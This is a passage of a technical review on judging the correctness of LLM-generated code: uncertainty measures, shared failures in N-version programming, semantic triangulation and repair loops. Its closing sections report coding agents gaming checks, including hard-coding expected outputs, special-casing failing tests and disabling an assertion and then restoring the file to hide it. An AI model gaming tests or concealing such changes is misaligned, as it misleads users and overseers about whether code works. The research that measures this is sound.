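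How well the measure works depends mainly on how one groups the programs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapted the measure to code by using symbolic execution to group them. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared this with four other grouping methods on LiveCodeBench. Running the programs and comparing their outputs gave the strongest correlation with correctness. Symbolic execution often reached its 30-second time limit and then treated the programs as equivalent. It also explored invalid inputs when no limits were set on them.

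Methods developed for text do badly on code because they use a language-inference model, which judges whether one piece of text follows from another. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that such a model put nearly all programs in the same group, regardless of what the programs did. They instead asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. On LiveCodeBench, this raised the AUROC from near chance for most models to between 0.83 and 0.86. On 270 SQL problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84.

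Bouchard and colleagues don't run the programs, so their method suits testers who have no access to the database. Their checks suggest that the judge rarely groups non-equivalent queries together but may separate up to 45% of equivalent ones. Such separations make the model look less certain than it is. They still recommend running the programs when a reliable environment is available.

#### Adding a second model

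Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, but another model may not make it. Wei and colleagues therefore pool programs from two models and calculate the entropy of the combined groups. The result equals the average of the two models' entropies plus a term for the disagreement between the models. If one model always writes B and the other always writes A, each has an entropy of 0, but the pool has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69.

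They generated 12 programs per problem, either all from one model or six from each of two models, and measured the correlation between entropy and the average share of hidden tests the programs passed. A more negative correlation is better, because entropy should be higher when the programs pass fewer tests.

| Models | First model alone | Second model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
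| gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise the gain from pooling over the first model in each pair, such as from −0.674 to −0.740. The gain over the better model in each pair is much smaller, and for the first pair it almost disappears. Pooling is still useful to a tester who doesn't know which model's disagreement is more informative, but it can't help when both models make the same mistake. Wei and colleagues excluded tasks with several correct behaviours, so their results don't show how pooling would affect false alarms on such tasks.

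### Signals from inside the model

Generating ten programs to assess one wastes computation if the model's internal state already indicates whether the program is right. For every token it writes, a model computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to make predictions from these numbers.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains probes to predict whether the semantic entropy for a request will be high or low. One version uses the hidden state from just before the model starts writing, so once trained, it can make a prediction without generating any programs. But it predicts disagreement rather than error, so if a model always wrote B, even a perfect probe would predict low entropy.

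Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes to predict correctness directly. The training data came from four models' attempts at LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench problems, labeled correct or incorrect using the benchmarks' tests. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench using the hidden state at a single token. More elaborate probes that used many tokens were not consistently better.

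| Measure | What it requires | AUROC on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, as run by He and colleagues | Ten programs and their outputs | 0.53–0.69 |
| SDE, from He and colleagues | Ten programs and their outputs | 0.79–0.83 |
| Functional entropy, from Bouchard and colleagues | Eleven programs and a model to compare them | 0.83–0.86 |
| Probe for correctness, from Klassert | One program, hidden states and labelled training data | up to 0.90 |

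The studies used different models and settings, and the last figure is the best result rather than a range, so the table doesn't establish that probes are better. In principle, a probe trained on correctness could detect an error that all the candidates share, which no measure of disagreement within one model can do. But the tester needs access to the hidden states, which companies that offer models only online usually don't provide. Training also requires many programs already known to be right or wrong. Someone with only the March request would have to use a probe trained on other tasks, and Klassert found that probes often performed worse when moved to real software projects.

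Klassert also tried to locate faults within a program. For programs already known to be wrong, the best probe ranked a faulty line in its top three 81% of the time. Picking out faulty lines was much harder when the set also included correct programs. A tester could therefore use such a probe to decide which lines to read first after another check has rejected a candidate.

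## Why generated programs make the same mistakes

If most of the candidate programs share a mistake, a vote will choose it and a measure of disagreement will barely detect it. A *common-mode failure* occurs when several programs are wrong on the same input, often for the same reason. The usefulness of a vote depends mainly on how often this happens.

### What a shared failure costs

Suppose that each program is wrong on 30% of inputs, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of the programs are wrong, which has the probability

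3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216.

For an odd number *n* of programs, each wrong with probability *p*, the formula is

Σ*ₖ*>*ₙ*/₂ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* programs. With eleven programs the result is about 8%, and it keeps falling towards zero as *n* grows.

Now suppose that 20 of the 30 percentage points come from a failure that all the programs share. Every program is wrong on those 20% of inputs, so every majority is wrong too. On the other 80%, each program is wrong with probability 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, which keeps its total error at 30%. A majority of three is wrong on 4.3% of these inputs, and a majority of eleven on 0.1%. The total error is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.043 = 0.234 for three programs and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.201 for eleven.

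| Programs in the vote | Error if failures are independent | Error if 20 points are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 20.1% |

The shared failure makes little difference with three programs, but with eleven it accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. Adding more programs cannot bring the error below 20%.

The calculation counts a vote as wrong whenever most of its members are wrong, even if their outputs differ. In practice, models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a general-knowledge or reasoning question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another. Both rates were at least about twice the baseline.

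### The experiment of 1986

The question is older than language models. In *N-version programming*, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions on every input and uses the majority output. Supporters expected large gains in reliability because they assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

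Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted program.

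Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate *pᵢ* and calculated the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input:

*P* = 1 − Π*ᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*) − Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* Π*ⱼ*≠*ᵢ* (1 − *pⱼ*).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that no version fails and that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, the formula gives about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The experiment produced 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed together.

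The students hadn't copied from each other, and the common faults that the researchers examined first all appeared in programs from both universities. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing only for an angle of 0°, forgetting that 180° also means a straight line.

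About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove unusual faults more easily than common ones. If so, a tester who has discarded every candidate that crashes or breaks a rule should be more suspicious of agreement among the rest, because any remaining mistakes are more likely to be shared.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with the original specification. They used 23 models in five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of the other 21, 12 delivered no program, five crashed, and four gave wrong outputs.

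On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Using different languages or agents didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of versions that both failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

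Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many versions instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A version with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

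The specification was ambiguous for two other conditions. It allowed programmers to calculate an angle in either of two equivalent ways, which could give different results after rounding. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle fault looks like a geometry mistake in a part of the task that was hard rather than unclear. Knight and Leveson had also found no ambiguity behind the students' common faults.

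#### What the vote gained

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and counted an input as a failure when at least two of the three were wrong.

| Failures per million inputs | Single versions | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% (27 of 48) | 68% (11,844 of 17,296) |

If 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and two others both failed on another 10, the totals would match the published ones exactly: 429 coincident failures, 11,844 groups without a failure, and an average of 131 failures per group. The 419 inputs are presumably those that expose the circle fault, since the Rust versions failed on nothing else and also had 419 coincident failures.

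On this reading, 157 of an average version's 387 failures occur on the shared inputs, and the vote removes only 26 of those. It removes nearly all of the other 230, most of which come from a single bad version. The chance of failing on the 419 shared inputs drops only from 37.5% for a single version to 31% for a group of three. The vote therefore protects well against an unusually poor program, but much less against a mistake that versions share.

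### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, provided that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let *θ*(*x*) be the *difficulty* of input *x*, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two independently written programs both fail on that particular input with probability *θ*(*x*)². For a random input *X*, the probability is

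E[*θ*(*X*)²] = (E[*θ*(*X*)])² + Var[*θ*(*X*)].

The first term on the right is what we would expect if the failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that half of a model's programs for the March request contain candidate B's join and the rest are correct, and that one month in five includes an order with several refunds. The difficulty is then 0.5 in those months and 0 in the others, so an average program is wrong in 10% of months. Two randomly chosen programs are both wrong in 0.2 × 0.5² = 5% of months, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

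Eckhardt and Lee's model fits generated programs well. If a user sends the same request to the same language model in separate conversations, it generates the programs independently. Their failures still aren't independent, because the programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs written by two different methods, which could be two language models. Each method has its own difficulty function, *θ*_A and *θ*_B, and the probability that both programs fail is

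E[*θ*_A(*X*)] · E[*θ*_B(*X*)] + Cov[*θ*_A(*X*), *θ*_B(*X*)].

The covariance can be small or negative if inputs that are hard for one model are easy for the other. Mixing models can therefore help in a way that generating more programs from one model can't.

### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether generated programs fail independently, using 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five samples for each combination. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem, two thirds of which were edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

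If two programs fail *Fᵢ* and *Fⱼ* of *T* tests independently, they should share *FᵢFⱼ*/*T* failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures. In fact, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than predicted on the ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on the edge cases. The prediction assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of this excess may reflect the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, though the programs fail together either way.

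The average reliability of a single program, meaning the probability that it passes every test for a problem, was 0.88. A vote among three programs raised it to 0.90, and a vote among five to 0.91. To judge this gain, Nogueira and colleagues define *redundancy effectiveness* as

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

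A value of 1 means that the vote achieved the full gain possible with independence. The values were 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but independence would have raised it to about 0.95.

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
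| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt style was meant to elicit unconventional solutions. The choice of models to combine also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

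Different failure patterns don't always mean different mistakes. The researchers read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected. On that problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as grid size, and ignored how the values were arranged. A tester who counted the patterns would have overestimated the variety of the programs.

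The study left out the largest models, so its exact figures may not apply to them. Ron and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and still found that different agents shared failures. Researchers disagree about whether better models make more or less similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers.

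### Better than the average or better than the best

The two 2026 experiments seem to support opposite advice. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful because it cut the average number of failures by two thirds. Nogueira and colleagues report that no mixture of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97.

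The results are compatible because they compare voting with different baselines. Comparing a vote with the average version measures its benefit to a user who would otherwise pick a program at random, while comparing it with the best version measures its benefit to a user who already knows which program or model to choose. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 single versions never failed, including all 11 that Codex wrote, so no vote could improve on them. A user who had chosen Codex from the start would have done better than with an average group of three, but only the million comparisons with a trusted program showed that Codex was the right choice.

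The 1986 data show the same contrast. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, an average single version failed on about 698 inputs in a million, and an average group of three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Without the worst version, the improvement is 11-fold. Some groups of three were still considerably less reliable than some single versions.

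The gain from voting is hard to predict. In a later experiment with 20 human-written versions, which Littlewood and colleagues also analysed, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensor failures the test simulated. The gain was smallest where the versions were most reliable. The 1986 data showed no such pattern, so it is unclear whether voting will become less useful as models improve.

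Without reference outputs, a tester can't identify the best program for a new request, but may know which model usually does best on similar tasks. Starting with that model is sensible, as is being cautious about letting weaker ones outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen named this problem in code generation the "popularity trap".

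### Changing the problem so that mistakes no longer match

If a model makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same request, one remedy is to give it a different request whose solution can still confirm the original one. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, do this mainly by turning the problem around. Their most productive variant works as follows:

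1. A model picks one of the program's inputs and rewrites the request. The new program must take the output and the remaining inputs, and return every value of the chosen input that would produce that output.
2. The model generates programs for the original request and, separately, for the inverted one. The experiments used samples of 30.
3. Software runs each original program *p* together with each inverse program *q* on generated test inputs and checks whether they correspond.
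4. It scores groups of corresponding programs as CodeT does, by multiplying the number of original programs by the number of inverse programs, and returns an original program from the best group.
5. If no pair corresponds, it returns nothing.

With the other inputs fixed, two programs correspond if they meet three conditions for every value *x* of the chosen input and all outputs *o* and *o′*:

- *x* ∈ *q*(*p*(*x*)), so the inverse recovers the original value;
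- *p*(*x′*) = *p*(*x*) for every *x′* ∈ *q*(*p*(*x*)), so every value it returns leads to the same output;
- *q*(*o*) and *q*(*o′*) have no value in common if *o* ≠ *o′*.

For the March request, the inverted problem could be to find the amount of order 101 from customer 1's revenue, the other order of 50, and the refunds of 20 and 10. Candidate A returns revenue of 120, so a correct inverse calculates 120 − 50 + 30 = 100, which is the right amount. Candidate B returns 220, so the same inverse calculates 200 and the pair fails. B could pass only with an inverse that also counts the order twice, by solving 2*x* + 50 − 30 = 220. A model is unlikely to write that inverse by accident, because it would have to divide by the number of refunds.

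The method can fail on candidate D, which ignores refunds and reports 150. If the model also ignores refunds in the inverted problem, it calculates 150 − 50 = 100, and the two wrong programs correspond. Inverting the problem makes it harder to repeat a calculation error, but both programs can still share a misunderstanding of the request.

#### Why agreement becomes stronger evidence

In an ordinary vote, the most common error is also the one most likely to find a match. If *πᵢ* is the share of programs with behaviour *i*, and *c* is the correct behaviour, two programs that agree are correct with probability

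*π_c*² / Σ*ᵢ* *πᵢ*².

In the vote with five B, three A, one C and one D, this is 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%. With triangulation, the probability becomes

*π_c* *π′_c* / Σ*ᵢ* *πᵢ* *π′ᵢ*,

where *π′ᵢ* is the share of inverse programs that correspond to behaviour *i*. Suppose that 30% of the inverse programs are correct, 5% match B's error, 10% match each of the other two errors, and the rest match nothing. The probability that a matching pair is correct rises to 0.09 / 0.135 = 67%, although the model is no better at solving either problem.

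Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable transformation exists if the model's errors meet certain assumptions. They also use the proof assistant Lean to verify that their checks link each behaviour of the original program to exactly one behaviour of its counterpart. Neither proof shows that a real model makes different mistakes on the inverted problem, so experiments are needed to test this.

#### Requests with several right answers

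When a request has several valid answers, a correct program may return only one of the answers the inverse program allows. Dai and colleagues therefore add a third program that lists all valid outputs for an input, such as both customers when two tie for the best March revenue. The software checks this list against the inverse program, then accepts an original program if its output is on the list.

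In one such problem, the task was to replace question marks in a text so that the characters of a second text appeared in it in order. Only 7% of GPT-4o's programs behaved like the correct solution, while 23% shared the most common error. Voting would select a program with that error, but triangulation found the correct program.

#### Results and limits

Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. A program that passed triangulation was on average 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the strongest rival check. Translating the problem into Chinese and comparing the solutions helped very little, which suggests that the new problem must require a different algorithm, not just different wording.

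The complete method was also compared with a rule that returns a program only if at least half of the sampled programs behave the same way. The share of returned programs that were correct was about 7 percentage points higher with triangulation. On 31 problems with several valid answers, the advantage was 10 percentage points, but with so few problems it could be due to chance.

In two thirds of the failures, the method returned nothing although the sample contained a correct program. Usually the model couldn't solve the transformed problem, but sometimes the rewriting had lost a detail, such as when "the maximum value at any time" became "the maximum value". In the other third, the method returned a wrong program. Half of these cases, 17% of all failures, came from matching errors, often because the model's inverse program contained a solution to the original problem. For example, an inverse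 of B could try different amounts for order 101 until B's own calculation gave 220. It would then return 100 and appear to confirm B. A tester can look for this by reading the inverse program. Most of the remaining wrong programs passed because the test inputs didn't expose their faults.

The method also takes 2.5 times as long as a plain vote and uses 4.9 times as many tokens, according to Dai and colleagues. But their figures for individual models range from 3 to 14 times as many tokens, depending on the model and the variant.

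Some requests have no useful inverse. If the shop asks only whether March revenue exceeded 200, the answer "yes" fits too many sets of orders to list. Optimisation problems are difficult too, because it is often unclear how to invert a solution that isn't optimal. The experiments covered only self-contained contest problems, so they don't show how well the method works on programs that join tables or update a database.

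## Repairing a program from execution feedback

When a check fails, the tester can give the model *execution feedback* (error messages, outputs or intermediate values) and ask for a corrected program. Good feedback can show the model where the fault is, but a wrong check can lead it to break a correct program.

### The repair loop and its stopping rule

1. Run the program on some inputs and apply the checks.
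2. If every check passes, stop and return the program.
3. Otherwise, give the model the request, the program and the feedback.
4. Run the revised program through the same checks, and repeat until a version passes or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The stopping rule determines which programs the model revises. The model revises any program that fails a check, even if the program is correct, and the loop stops without repairing a wrong program that passes every check.

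| Feedback | What it can reveal | In the March example |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | Where and why the program stopped | Nothing, because all four candidates finish |
| Mismatch with an expected output | That the output is wrong, if the expected output is right | D returns 60 where a test expects 50 |
| Intermediate values | Where a calculation goes wrong | Order 101 appears twice in B's joined table |

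Intermediate values don't show whether they are correct, so the model has to infer that order 101 shouldn't appear twice. A failed rule check, such as one that finds a missing row, reveals an error as a mismatch with an expected output does, but it assumes less about the correct output.

#### A repair that works

Candidate C fails the row-count check because it returns two rows for three customers. The feedback should also include the missing customer's number, 3. C's query starts from the orders:

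```sql
SELECT o.customer, SUM(o.amount - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0)) AS revenue
FROM march_orders o
LEFT JOIN refund_totals r ON r.order_no = o.order_no
GROUP BY o.customer;
```

Here `refund_totals` has one row per refunded order, and `COALESCE` replaces a blank with 0. Customer 3 has no orders, so no row for that customer ever enters the query. The model can fix this by starting from the customers:

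```sql
SELECT c.customer,
       COALESCE(SUM(o.amount - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0)), 0) AS revenue
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN march_orders o ON o.customer = c.customer
LEFT JOIN refund_totals r ON r.order_no = o.order_no
GROUP BY c.customer;
```

The new version returns 120, 80 and 0. But the model could also have passed the row-count check by adding a fixed row for customer 3, or by rewriting the query with B's join, so the tester should rerun every check after a revision, including those that passed before.

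#### A repair that does harm

Suppose the model has written candidate A and several tests. One is the incorrect test for an order of 60 with two refunds of 5, which has an expected output of 110 instead of 50.

A returns 50 and fails. The model looks for a change that produces 110 and finds B's join. The other tests still pass because they have at most one refund per order, so the loop stops and returns B. On the shop's own data, customer 1's calculated revenue rises from 120 to 220.

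Whether repair helps on average depends on how many programs were right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of correct programs, *f* the share of those that fail a check, and *h* the probability that the model then breaks one. Let *d* be the share of wrong programs that fail a check, and *g* the probability that the model then fixes one. A round of repair changes the share of correct programs by

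(1 − *p*) · *d* · *g* − *p* · *f* · *h*.

When *f* = 0.3, *h* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.3, repair raises the share of correct programs by 12 percentage points if 40% are correct at first. If 90% are correct at first, repair lowers the share by 3 points, because there are few incorrect programs to fix and many correct ones to break.

### Self-debugging with 2024 models

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects. Four models from 2024 each wrote a program and ten tests per problem, then had up to two rounds of repair. In some runs, the model received only a notice that its program was wrong. In others, it also received the test input, the expected output and the actual output. In a third group, it received the values of the program's variables before and after each block of code, without an expected output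 or a verdict. For comparison, the researchers also ran the repair loop with the benchmarks' own tests.

The table gives the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval+ after two rounds.

| Model | First attempt | True tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details | Intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
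| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

Every model did better when it repaired its programs using feedback from the true tests, but worse when it used tests it had written itself. On these basic problems, programs that failed the model's own tests were more often correct than wrong. Detailed feedback from those tests did more harm than a simple pass/fail result, presumably because it gave the model a specific wrong output to aim for.

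Showing models intermediate values instead of expected outputs avoided most of the damage, because wrong expected outputs could no longer mislead them. But it did little to help them repair programs. Three models gained 0.6 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.8.

On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, more of the failing programs were actually wrong. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round of repair using pass/fail verdicts from its own tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still fell from 55.8% to 49.3% after two rounds using detailed feedback. Intermediate values from execution helped all four models, but by at most 1.6 points, or seven of the 450 problems.

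These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Better models write fewer wrong tests, which lowers *f*, but they also get more programs right on the first attempt, so there are more correct programs that a repair based on a wrong test could break.

Trustworthy feedback can make repair very effective. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) combines random test inputs, instrumented runs and code audits to find defects in agent-written compilers, which are programs that translate code into another form. The repair agents received a detailed record of each detected defect and fixed all of them, but this result doesn't cover defects the testing missed.

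### What agents gain from writing tests

Coding agents run the repair loop themselves and decide when to test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Six models attempted every issue using a simple agent that could only run commands. The standard prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the details to the model. Four of the models then attempted every issue again with instructions either to write new test files or to write none.

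In the first 3,000 runs, the models differed greatly in how often they wrote tests. The last column compares assertions with statements that print a value from the running program.

| Model | Issues solved | Runs with new test files | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | too few files |
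| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 5.0 |

The agents seem to have used their test files largely to look at intermediate values. Depending on the model, 70% to 78% of the print statements showed results, intermediate values or object fields.

Changing the instructions altered the agents' habits much more than their results.

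| Model | Instruction | Runs that switched as instructed | Issues solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

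None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. For these models and tasks, Chen and colleagues found no clear benefit from writing more test files, but a large saving from writing fewer.

This doesn't show that testing is useless, because agents told to write no new test files could still run the projects' existing tests. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking's loss also extends to 6.4 percentage points. Each condition ran only once per issue, and some of the original runs used an older release of the agent software. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of issues with both prompts, but it solved 27 only with the new prompt and a different 27 only with the old one. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

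A new request like the March report has no existing tests, and tests written by other people can contain information that the agent lacks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), leaving human-written tests for earlier requests in the project raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The tests helped prevent changes from breaking existing behaviour, but they also contained names and conventions that later requests relied on, so catching faults may account for only part of the gain.

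### When passing the checks becomes the goal

A repair loop accepts any change that makes the checks pass, whether or not the program is now correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which two older models revised their code using generated tests, while the researchers withheld other tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the withheld ones. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests and 64 of those failed the withheld ones. Revision therefore increased the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 22, but the number that passed both sets by only 8. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9.

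Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found larger gaps when agents built 30 complete systems, such as databases and compilers. The agents could see tests of individual features. The researchers held back tests that combined the same features, and measured

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that stored the expected output for each visible test program. Used as the compiler, this table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it chose the table.

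Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent implemented each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. A large Δ is therefore a sign of a weak check but doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

Neither longer searches nor added visible tests of combined features reliably closed the gap. The added tests reduced it from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

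#### Fitting the visible cases

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar failures when coding agents built or improved other agents. On 20 of the 25 tasks, the coding agent could see two sample cases, and the researchers graded its work on six others. Eleven of the agents built from scratch finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the others.

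Part of this gap comes from missing functions, because the hidden cases covered parts of the written requirement that the samples left out. The other five tasks allow a closer comparison, since their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders' improvements averaged 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. The process kept the version with the best visible score, which exaggerates the visible improvement when scores vary by chance. But the researchers also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of these 25 runs.

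One builder, Qwen3.6, had to produce an agent that analyses databases. Its 2,073-line script matched the two sample requests by their wording and ran queries written for them. Over ten rounds, the script's score on the samples rose from 38 to a peak of 99, but all six hidden cases failed, five of them with the message "Unknown case type: None".

Feedback also led to some genuine repairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved a web-research agent whose first revision had scored zero on all 50 visible cases. It found that the revision no longer sent an authorisation header with its requests, restored the header, and made other improvements. The final agent scored 46 on the hidden cases, compared with 18 for the original.

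#### Exploiting wrong tests

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating by agents. It changes the tests of coding tasks to contradict the request, so no correct program can pass them and any pass is an exploit. It found that frontier models often cheated, and that stronger models generally cheated more.

Recent rates vary widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on two kinds of impossible task. One kind has a single wrong expected output, and the other has tests that contradict each other.

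| Model | Passes with one wrong expected output | Passes with contradictory tests | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

The overall rates understate the problem for a tester who has one wrong generated test. In that case, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 43% of the time. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that earlier models also had high rates, with Claude Opus 4.6 exploiting the tests on 45.0% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. The set-ups may differ, so these figures don't establish a trend.

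Every exploit Ghosh found was a *special case*, code that treats the failing test's input differently. An agent given the wrong test from the March example could keep candidate A and add a line that returns 110 for an order of 60 with two refunds of 5. That would do less damage than turning A into B, because A would still be right on almost all other data. But it would hide from the user that the test conflicts with the request, which the user needs to know.

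Agents can also weaken the test. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests and then restored the file, so the final files didn't show the change.

#### Reports of success

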